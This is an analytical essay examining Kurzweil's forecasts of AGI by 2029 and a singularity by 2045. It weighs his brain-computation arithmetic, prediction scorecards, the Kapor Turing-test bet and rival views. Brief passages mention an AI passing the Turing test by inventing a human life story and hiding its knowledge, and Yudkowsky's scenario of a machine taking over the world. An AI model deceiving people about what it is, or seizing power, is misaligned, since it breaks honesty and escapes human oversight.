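
10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil called this estimate conservatively high and expected ordinary silicon circuits to reach it before 2020. On his 2001 curve, that much computing costs $1,000 in about 2023.

Later counts put the number of neurons at about 86 billion, close to Kurzweil's figure. The other two factors are much less certain. Neuroscientists usually give several thousand connections per neuron, and an average neuron in the cortex fires about once a second, far below Kurzweil's 200 times. With 86 billion neurons, 7,000 connections per neuron and one signal a second, the total is 6 × 10^14, about a thirtieth of his.

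The true figure could also be much higher, because his formula counts each signal crossing a connection as a single calculation. If neurons do a lot of computing internally, as in Vinge's scenario where the singularity never happens, the formula leaves out most of that work. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods and judged that 10^15 calculations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

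Kurzweil also thought a machine might not have to imitate every neuron. The researcher Lloyd Watts had modeled more than a dozen regions of the human auditory system. According to Kurzweil, this work showed that a program could do a region's job with about a thousandth of the computing its neurons could in theory perform. If that held for the whole brain, 2 × 10^13 calculations per second would be enough.

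Hardware fell far behind Kurzweil's curve. The average AI chip sold in late 2025 gave about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000. At that price, his full 2 × 10^16 costs about $110,000, which any AI laboratory can afford. The shortfall delays the date when an ordinary person could own a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, but it matters less for the first AGI, which needs only one owner who can afford the hardware.

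The estimate covers only the computation needed to run a mind, though, and creating one takes more. Kurzweil accepted that a machine would need an education, but expected it to go quickly because electronic circuits are more than ten million times faster than the brain's. This argument counts the speed twice, since his estimate is already in calculations per second. A machine with the brain's capacity and equally good methods of learning would need twenty years to learn what a person learns in twenty years. To learn it in a month, it would need 240 times the capacity.

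### How much an error in the estimate matters

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil wrote that much higher or lower estimates of the brain's capacity, even by orders of magnitude, shift his dates by only a few years. If computing per dollar doubles every D years, and the true requirement is F times the estimate, the delay is:

delay = D × log2(F)

Making up for a hundredfold error takes 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years if computing doubles every year. On Kurzweil's curve, where the doublings keep getting quicker, it takes 5.8 years from 2023. If computing doubles every 2.2 years, which is closer to the measured pace of AI chips, it takes 14.6 years. A thousandfold error takes 10 years to make up if computing doubles every year and 22 if it doubles every 2.2 years, and a millionfold error takes 20 or 44.

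Kurzweil is right that exponential growth makes the date fairly insensitive to errors in the estimate, but the size of the shift depends on how fast computing doubles. The claim also applies only to hardware. Kurzweil himself considered software the harder part of the forecast, and if people need an extra twenty years to work it out, AGI could be twenty years late however cheap computing gets.

### Software from the brain

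Kurzweil expected people to develop the software by learning how the brain works and copying its methods. In 2002 he reported that scientists had detailed models of several dozen of the several hundred types of neuron, and had reverse-engineered two dozen of the several hundred brain regions. He expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections up close. He concluded that people would understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers "well within thirty years".

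AI Impacts reconstructs the fuller argument from *The Singularity Is Near*. In the book, Kurzweil observed that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were growing at about the same rate, and that researchers quickly turned new data into working models. But he never compared this progress with hardware progress or converted it into years, so AI Impacts points out that it's unclear why the software should be ready in time.

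Kurzweil's figures from 2002 suggest that understanding of the brain grew much more slowly than data about it. If the number of reverse-engineered brain regions had doubled every year, it would have risen from two dozen to 400 in about four years. Scientists would have nearly finished reverse-engineering the brain by 2006, but they are still nowhere near finishing.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore combines his curve, which gives 2023 for the hardware, with his own judgment that the software would take six more years.

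### Why 2045

For the singularity, Kurzweil compares all human brains with the computers that industry makes in a year. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the calculation goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. By then the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers can do 10^26 calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also come to 10^26, so industry is adding the equivalent of the whole human race every year.
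4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26, and each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

The biggest gap in Kurzweil's argument for 2045 is why the singularity should require a billionfold expansion of intelligence. He wrote that the early 2030s wouldn't be a singularity because the expansion wouldn't yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the 2040s should transform the world when those of the early 2030s don't. It suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

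The table shows how much the choice matters. The first column of dates uses Kurzweil's 2001 curve, and the other two start from his early-2030s figure, taken here as 2032. All three assume constant spending of $10^12 a year.

| Each year's new computing, compared with all human brains | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2032 | 2032 |
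| A thousand times | 2034 | 2042 | 2054 |
| A million times | 2042 | 2052 | 2076 |
| A billion times | 2049 | 2062 | 2098 |

No column gives 2045 as the year the multiple reaches a billion. To get from equality in 2032 to a billion times in 2045, computing would have to double every five months, faster than even Kurzweil's curve allows. On his curve, the multiple in 2045 is about 24 million.

Kurzweil has since used smaller numbers to describe the singularity. In 2024 he told the *Guardian* that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and in January 2026 he defined the singularity as people becoming 1,000 times more intelligent by merging with AI. These multiples refer to the intelligence of people, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier billionfold figure. But if computing doubles every year, a thousandfold gain takes ten years and a billionfold gain takes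 thirty, yet Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045.

The uncertainty about the brain's computing power matters here too. At late-2025 prices, $1 trillion spent on average AI chips would buy the equivalent of nine million brains at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second each. With the thousandfold reduction that Kurzweil drew from Watts's work, the same chips would equal nine billion brains, slightly more than the world's population. So the first threshold is already within reach on Kurzweil's lower estimate, but ten doublings away on his higher one.

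AI Impacts lists two smaller problems. Kurzweil uses the computing capacity produced in a year when he needs the total in operation. This makes little difference, because if production doubles every year and machines last four years, the total is less than twice the latest year's output. He also argues that machines have advantages over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at full capacity, but a machine can have these advantages and still be worse than a person overall.

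### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step in a *Technology Review* essay called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They granted that hardware would keep improving. But they thought that software with human-level intelligence would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and they saw no sign that such understanding grows exponentially.

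Allen and Greaves called the obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. The brain should be an extreme case, since evolution has shaped its individual structures over millions of years. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near.

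Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He mainly argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen thought, because the genome that specifies it is too small. He had already used this argument in *Bet 1*, where he estimated that the genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information once repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word takes up. The brain's connections contain about a million times more information. Kurzweil explained the difference by saying that the genome sets up processes that start with partly random wiring, which then organizes itself through experience.

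He also denied that software progress was slow. On one production-planning problem, computers became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

The planning example is a single well-defined problem, so it is weak evidence that people were getting closer to general intelligence. The genome argument is stronger, but it supports the possibility of AGI much better than it supports the 2029 date. It shows that a fairly compact design can grow into a human mind, if we take the cell's chemistry and the outside world as given. Such a design can still be extremely hard to find. There are 2^184,000,000 possible strings of 23 million bytes, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours.

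### What happened instead

Developers built capable AI by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, then training them further on tasks where a computer or a person could score the results. The basic idea of a neural network came from neuroscience, but nobody arrived at today's language models by reverse-engineering brain regions one after another. Kurzweil's capillary scanners don't exist. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons.

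Allen and Greaves seem to have been right that understanding the brain is slow work, but they were wrong to think AI required it first. People can train a network to do something without understanding how they do it themselves or, often, how the network does it.

Kurzweil was wrong about the route, but parts of his 2002 argument have held up well. He wrote that nobody would program intelligence link by link, and that once a machine had mastered basic language, it could extend its knowledge by reading all human literature and millions of websites. Kapor thought this would fail because people learn mainly from experience, and most of what they know about bodies, perception and feelings never gets written down. He thought a machine that had scanned a library would be an idiot savant that a judge could easily unmask. Language models have learned much more from text than Kapor expected, including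 a good deal about physical objects and emotions, though his point still has some force for physical skills.

If AGI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a lot of credit for holding to that date through decades when most experts thought it absurdly early, but his method will deserve much less. He assumed that $1,000 of hardware would match the brain by 2023, which was too optimistic by a factor of roughly a hundred, and that brain science would supply the software. Developers instead spent billions of dollars on hardware and made the software in another way, neither of which was part of his calculation.

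A looser version of the method did better. In this version, computing power is the main bottleneck, and workable software will follow once there's enough of it. Many of the central ideas behind today's networks are decades old, and they began to work impressively when developers had the computing power and data to use them at scale. Kurzweil, unlike Allen, expected something like this. But the looser version can't be used to predict a specific year, because it doesn't specify how much computing power is enough or how long the software will take to follow.

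### Moravec's 2010 and Good's twentieth century

Moravec had already used almost the same method to predict an earlier date. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes his confident 1988 prediction that exponential growth would lead to "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010". In his book *Mind Children*, published that year, he estimated the brain's capacity at 10^13 calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach this by 2010 and a $1,000 machine by 2030.

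The hardware arrived early. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^13 calculations per second by about 2002 and 10^15 in 2008, but nothing close to humanlike AI appeared in either year. So either Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was far too low, or software can lag behind hardware by more than a decade. Either problem would be enough to ruin a forecast made this way, including Kurzweil's. He used a higher estimate for the brain and a smaller hardware budget, and both choices gave him a later date.

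Good's missed forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century is less relevant to the method, because he wrote his paper before Moore published his trend. In the paper's first sentence, which the blogger jefftk (2026) highlights in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He therefore had a reason to hope for an early date as well as to expect one.

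The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists other famous failed predictions, such as AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. But the site includes only predictions that have failed or whose dates haven't arrived, so readers can't use it to tell how often such predictions succeed.

### Kurzweil's scorecards

Kurzweil often cites his record of predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many for 2009 and 2019, and several people have scored their accuracy.

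| Who judged | Predictions for | Number of predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

Kurzweil's two counts of his correct predictions are 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. He told Fortune (2017) that 78% of the 147 were correct "exactly to the year". When the interviewer asked for one that didn't come true, he named self-driving cars by 2009, but added that this wasn't completely wrong because a few experimental ones existed, a standard so lenient that very few predictions would fail it.

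Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the independent assessments. In the first, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. In the main group, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were "cannot decide". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own predictions.

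Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, which did considerably worse. His 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings, of which about half were "false" and another 15% "weakly false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they rated false. Kurzweil did particularly badly on virtual reality.

These percentages are rough, because the volunteers knew whose predictions they were judging and many statements were vague. The total also depends on how one divides the statements into separate predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting little change in local roads. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say whether anyone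 else writing in 1999 would have done better, though Armstrong suspected that most people would have done worse.

Some of the 2019 predictions came true a little late. Most teaching and many meetings moved online in 2020, though because of a pandemic rather than better technology. Good speech recognition and translation also arrived around then. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's software predictions were generally much better than those about biology or hardware design. For example, Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotubes to be replacing silicon by 2019.

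Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, likewise finds that Kurzweil's successful predictions are mostly about computing, while his forecasts about biology and medicine tend to be too early. Those biological and medical forecasts include his prediction that, by about 2032, medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy each year, and his earlier plan to get AI's software from brain scans.

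### The bet with Kapor

Kapor and Kurzweil bet $20,000 in 2002 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet, which are far stricter than those of most Turing tests. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each, 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it's human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. The final session is due in 2029, but Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes earlier.

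In 2014, news reports said that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in five-minute chats. Kurzweil said this hadn't won him his bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

More recent evidence is much stronger. In a study described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chatted with a person and a language model at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. The main experiment used five-minute conversations and ordinary participants, so it doesn't settle a bet that requires two-hour interviews with chosen judges. But the model was already out of date by late 2026. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's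 version of the Turing test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

The bet is still open. One obstacle to an early finish is that whoever calls for an early session has to pay for it. Another is that developers train their chatbots to be useful and to admit that they are machines, but an AI does better on this test if it can invent a convincing human life story and hide superhuman knowledge that could give it away.

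Kurzweil argued in 2002 that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed Turing test without fully human intelligence. The San Diego results make that doubtful, at least for short tests. Ben Bergen, who co-wrote the study, told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Kurzweil could therefore win the bet before AGI exists, or lose it even if AGI does exist by then.

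### 2029 from the end of 2026

Kurzweil has kept his prediction of AGI by 2029. In 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, thought Kurzweil had pushed the date back to about 2032, and Kurzweil emailed to correct him. In the email, which Marcus published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He said that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus stood by his own prediction that AGI won't arrive by 2029.

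Kurzweil repeated the forecast in an early 2026 interview, which TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarizes. He expected many things in 2026 to remind people of AGI, but didn't think they would be convinced until perhaps 2027 or 2028. He also defined AGI more strictly than the 2002 bet, which only required a machine to pass as a person. He said an AGI should be an expert in thousands of fields and combine insights from all of them.

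AI already meets part of this definition. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in mathematical analysis open since 1991. The same month, Microsoft published a study in which its AI system was right on 83% of very hard simulated medical cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. No person is an expert at this level in both mathematics and medicine, let alone in thousands of subjects.

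It's less clear that AI can do any cognitive task an educated person can. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, described a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of an educated person's work.

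Many forecasters now expect AGI before 2029. Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that his date was "starting to look like a conservative view". According to jefftk, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. The recent progress in AI research behind that estimate is a much better reason to take 2029 seriously than the price of computing was in 1999.

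## Why belief in the singularity leads to early dates for AGI

The belief that technology will speed up until it reaches a singularity can lead people to an early date for AGI in five ways, even if they don't accept Kurzweil's arithmetic for 2029. Some of these ways involve much better reasoning than others.

### AGI has to come first

Suppose someone thinks that there is a 50% chance of a singularity by 2045 and that it can't happen without AGI. They must then give AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045, because every future with a singularity by that year also has AGI by that year. The same reasoning applies to any other year, so their median date for AGI can't be later than their median date for the singularity.

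This argument is valid, but it gives an early date for AGI only if the singularity is itself expected early. Someone who expects the singularity in 2400 can put AGI in 2390. The argument also depends on premise 4, that AGI comes before the singularity. Vinge thought that biological improvement of the human brain might be enough for a singularity, and in that case AGI could come afterwards or never.

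The gap between AGI and the singularity depends on the kind of singularity expected. Kurzweil puts AGI sixteen years before the singularity. Someone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion might put it only a few months before, so a singularity in 2045 would mean AGI in 2044 or 2045. So for the same singularity date, belief in an explosion implies a later AGI than Kurzweil's gradual view does.

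Inferring an AGI date from a singularity date can also be circular. Good and Vinge estimated when people would build a smarter-than-human machine and expected the upheaval to follow, so working back from their singularity date to AGI just returns their original estimate. Kurzweil calculates his singularity date of 2045 separately from his AGI date of 2029, but he uses the same price trend for both, so 2045 is hardly independent support for 2029.

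### A century of work in thirty years

If progress is speeding up, the work that remains before AGI will take less time than it would at today's rate. In 2001, Kurzweil applied this reasoning to self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned about them, and a Nobel laureate on a panel replied that nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this a reasonable estimate at the rate of progress at the time. But he believed the rate doubles every decade, so he expected the work to take only 25 years. Those 25 years are now about up, and nobody has built such machines.

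The conversion can be written as a formula, which isn't Kurzweil's own but follows from his assumption about the doubling. If a goal needs X years of work at today's rate, the time until someone reaches it is:

years = 10 × log2(1 + 0.0693·X)

The number 0.0693 is ln 2 divided by 10. A different doubling time would replace both tens. The table gives the results for several assumptions about how fast progress accelerates.

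| Work remaining, at today's rate | No acceleration | Rate doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 100 years | 100 | 43 | 30 | 19 |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 103 | 61 | 36 |

Suppose one researcher thinks AGI needs ten years of work at today's rate of progress, and another thinks it needs a thousand. If the rate stays constant, their predicted dates are 990 years apart. If it doubles every decade, the dates are only 54 years apart, and raising the higher estimate tenfold would add only 33 years. Someone who accepts the doubling would expect AGI after 2100 only if they thought it needed more than about 2,400 years of work at today's rate. Hardly anyone believes that, so adherents see even enormous difficulty as little reason to expect a late date.

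The effect on a whole AGI timeline is just as large. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AGI needs at most ten years of work at today's pace, a 50% chance that it needs at most a hundred, and a 90% chance that it needs at most a thousand. If progress doesn't accelerate, their median date is 2126, and they give a 10% chance that AGI comes after 3000. If the pace doubles every decade, the median moves to 2056 and the 90% point to 2087, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

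Acceleration of this kind barely shortens the shortest timelines, though. For AGI to arrive by the end of 2029, the remaining work must be something that would take no more than about 3.3 years at today's rate, compared with three years if there were no acceleration. The reasoning can reduce an estimate from centuries to decades, but someone who expects AGI in three years must already think it's nearly finished, and needs a different argument for that.

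The arithmetic is valid, but it assumes that progress in general is accelerating, and the evidence for that is poor. If progress is slowing down, the same formula gives later dates. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the US economy halves every thirteen years. If that continued and the number of researchers stayed the same, all future research would add up to only about 19 years of progress at today's rate, so a goal that needed a hundred years of work at that rate would never be reached.

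The formula also assumes that all of the work speeds up. Some of it may not, such as running long experiments or building power stations. Suppose AGI needs a thousand years of work at today's rate, and a tenth of that is steps that can't be sped up and must happen one after another. Those steps alone would take a century, however fast the rest goes.

Believers in the singularity may also misread other people's estimates. Kurzweil took the laureate to mean a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But the laureate might have meant a hundred calendar years, having already allowed for faster progress, in which case Kurzweil counted the acceleration twice. If the rate doubles every decade, a hundred calendar years contain about 14,800 years of progress at today's rate, so the two readings differ by a factor of almost 150. A believer who hears an AI researcher say "fifty years" and converts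 it to twenty may be making the same mistake.

### Hardware as a clock

Predicting when AGI will arrive requires an estimate of how much work is left, and nobody knows how to measure that. The price of computing can be measured and has a long record, so anyone who picks a price at which AGI should become possible can extrapolate the trend to a year. This probably explains much of the confidence in early dates.

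But AGI also needs software, so a hardware trend can at best give the earliest possible date. If someone is sure that good enough hardware will exist by 2030 but thinks the software has only an even chance of existing by 2060, their median for AGI is 2060, however precisely they can date the hardware.

In a 1996 essay, for example, Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, as Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010). Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete and gave up both the date and the argument. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, thought that the history of AI pointed to software as the main bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide.

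He may have separated the two too sharply, since cheap computing has also helped to advance the software. But we can't tell from chip prices how much sooner the software arrives with each doubling of computing power.

### Obstacles that stop counting

People who doubt an early date usually point to an obstacle. Developers might run out of good text to train on, for example, or today's methods might turn out to be bad at some essential kind of reasoning. An adherent who accepts premise 2 expects someone to find a way round each obstacle, as engineers did when vacuum tubes couldn't shrink any further. The adherent can therefore agree that an obstacle is real and still expect AGI by the same date.

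Fisher and Severini describe the underlying disagreement as one about whether innovations remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. A singularity requires innovations to outpace bottlenecks by a growing margin, which people already assume when they treat every obstacle as temporary.

Even when the assumption is correct, it shows only that AGI will come, and the predicted date can still be wrong if a solution arrives late. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. That market collapsed around 1987. Deep neural networks proved to be a better approach, but they only began to clearly outperform other methods in 2012. An adherent in 1987 who was sure that something would replace expert systems would have been right,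 but could have predicted the date 25 years too early.

Small risks of delay also add up. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in ten years if nothing goes wrong, but sees four possible obstacles, each with a 25% chance of adding another ten years. If the obstacles are independent, the chance that none of them causes a delay is only 32%, and the average delay is ten years. A forecaster who ignores each obstacle because it probably won't matter will therefore predict a wait of ten years, when the expected wait is twenty.

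Critics, though, can be too quick to predict a limit. In 2005 Modis, the physicist who prefers S-curves to exponentials, fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put the current rate in the United States at around 92%. Modis had presented his figure as notional, but it is a reminder that a fitted limit is also a guess. A general law about paradigms doesn't justify ignoring an obstacle. It's more sensible to ask what might replace the blocked method, who is working on it and how far they have got, and sometimes the answers will justify ignoring the obstacle.

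### Doubters as linear thinkers

Kurzweil blames the "intuitive linear view" for most forecasts that are later than his own. People still use this explanation. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* points out that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling twice a year, which would multiply it about a million-fold in a decade. It says people failed to see this coming because they are biased towards assuming that linear trends will continue.

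There's plenty of evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate exponentially growing figures. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave answers below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that this bias also affects household finances, since people who underestimate compound interest by more tend to borrow more and save less. They defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*).

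The pandemic prompted psychologists to test this again. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 46%.

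A month later, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers graphs of an imaginary virus over its first twenty days and asked how many cases there would be on day thirty. The volunteers guessed far too low, even though they were living through a real epidemic. They did much better when the graph used a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks like a straight line. For the slowest of the five viruses, which grew by an average of 31% a day, their guesses were about right. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

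Kurzweil is right that most people intuitively underestimate exponential trends, but it's less clear that they do so by assuming linear growth. Hutzler and colleagues cite older work in which people did extrapolate exponentially but with too small an exponent.

The argument goes wrong because a bias in judging exponential growth isn't evidence that a particular trend is exponential. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had generated the data from a formula or could look up the official counts. A forecaster looking at AI doesn't know whether the trend will stay exponential, which is what the doubters dispute.

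Expecting growth to slow down is often sensible, too. US coronavirus cases grew by about 34.5% a day in March 2020, according to Hutzler and colleagues. Starting from 1,000 cases, sixty more days at that rate would have produced 53 billion, more than six times the number of people on Earth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) notes in a footnote that most or all things studied with exponential models have some limit, so an S-curve may fit better in the long run. The experiments asked about the next ten days of an epidemic or a fixed rate of interest, for which the exponential answer was correct. Over a longer period, the "biased" answer may be closer to the truth.

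The bias can justify, at most, giving less weight to doubters' opinions. Suppose doubters are so prone to linear thinking that 90% of them would doubt AGI even if the trend were exponential, and all of them would doubt it if it weren't. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the trend is exponential, and then hears one of them express doubt, should lower that estimate to about 47%. The doubt is very weak evidence, but it isn't a reason to raise the estimate. To decide whether the trend is exponential, that person has to look at the evidence about the trend itself.

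Besides, many doubters don't rely on intuition. Modis has fitted S-curves for decades, and Nordhaus measures growth rates professionally. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a 2026 conference paper, fits an S-curve to data that METR, an organization that tests AI models, had used as evidence of exponential growth. By that fit, the period of fastest growth is already over. This may well be wrong, since AI has kept improving quickly in 2026, but the mistake would not come from extending a straight line.

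*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation in business administration, is the most direct test of the argument. Meikle expected people who are bad at estimating exponential growth to put AI too far in the future. One of his studies confirmed that people are bad at this. He asked 455 Americans to guess how much $1 would grow to at a fixed rate of interest. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for twenty years and 79% for forty. At 50% a year, almost everyone guessed too low.

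In a separate study, he recruited 388 people in the same way and asked them questions from earlier surveys of AI experts. Their median date for an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For an AI passing an hour-long Turing test, the public said 2030 and the experts said 2040. The people in this study were presumably as bad at compound interest as those in the first, yet they expected AI slightly sooner than the experts did.

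This evidence isn't conclusive, because different people answered the two sets of questions, the expert surveys were several years older, and the experts might have been biased too. But it counts against the idea that late dates for AGI come mainly from an inability to imagine exponential growth. People asked about AI probably don't extrapolate at all, and may instead think of films or of what their phones can do.

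Meikle still believes that the bias leads people to underestimate AI. In *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, a 2024 University of Kansas press release about a later version of the work, he assumes that AI has been progressing exponentially along with computing speed. He illustrates the bias by asking whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The press release gives the value of the doubled penny as "more than 184 billion dollars", but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

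### Believers who expect a long wait

A person can consistently believe in a singularity and expect AGI late, as Chalmers did in 2010. He argued that, barring what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI smarter than any human within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades more. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

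Chalmers's argument, like Good's, is no weaker if AGI takes a long time to arrive. He chose a timescale of centuries partly to be cautious, and thought that even this was soon enough to be interesting.

The economist Robin Hanson expects something like a singularity but doesn't rely on Kurzweil's law. In his account, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years since industrialization. Growth within each period is exponential, and nearly all of the acceleration happens in the two jumps between periods. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks machines that can replace human workers, most likely software copies of human brains, could cause such a jump, perhaps within a century or so.

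Someone who holds this view can't forecast by extending a smooth curve. The growth rate in 1700 gave little sign of the jump that followed, and today's rate may give just as little sign of the next one. Hanson also has only two earlier jumps to generalize from, so his dates are necessarily imprecise.

Hanson also tried to estimate AI progress directly. From 2012 he informally asked more than a dozen AI researchers how far their own specialties had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Most said less than a tenth of the way, and almost none had noticed any acceleration. At a steady pace, the rest would take at least another 180 years. If the rate of progress doubled every decade instead, 180 years of work would take less than forty. The same answers therefore support AGI around 2050 or well after 2190, depending entirely on whether one believes in the acceleration.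 (The researchers gave them before today's language models existed, and many would surely answer differently now.)

After abandoning his hardware forecast, Yudkowsky stopped extrapolating from curves of technological progress but still believed in an intelligence explosion. In a 2021 essay he described estimating AGI's arrival from the computing power of the brain as a trick that never works. Evolution and engineers may use computing power in completely different ways, so the date when hardware matches the brain's computing power is very weak evidence of when a machine will match its abilities. He was also reluctant to name particular years, but he has long warned that AGI could come soon, and he expects its effects to be far more sudden than Kurzweil does.

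Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this at length. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson recalls that they agreed machine intelligence was coming and would matter a lot. They disagreed about whether a single machine in a basement could grow powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world, as in Yudkowsky's preferred scenarios. That question is about what happens after AGI, and neither answer gives a date for AGI itself.

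### From AGI to the singularity

Some people expect AGI soon without expecting a singularity. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought it was AGI. He had also estimated that AI would add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because institutions, regulations and people's habits would slow its effects. These views are easier to combine because Cowen's standard for AGI is lower than many people's, but someone with a stricter standard could still agree with him about the bottlenecks.

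Many people probably come to expect AGI soon before they believe in a singularity, which is the reverse of the order this argument assumes. They use a language model at work, watch it improve for a year or two, and conclude that AGI is close. Then they come across Good's argument that a machine able to do AI research could improve itself. They may never have heard of the Law of Accelerating Returns, and they don't need it to reach either belief. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, and a singularity a 50% chance of following within ten years, should give at least a 40% chance of a singularity by 2045.

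This makes a correlation between the two beliefs hard to interpret. If people who believe in the singularity turn out to expect AGI sooner than others do, that belief may have shortened their timelines, their short timelines may have led them to believe in the singularity, or impressive AI may have led them to both beliefs.

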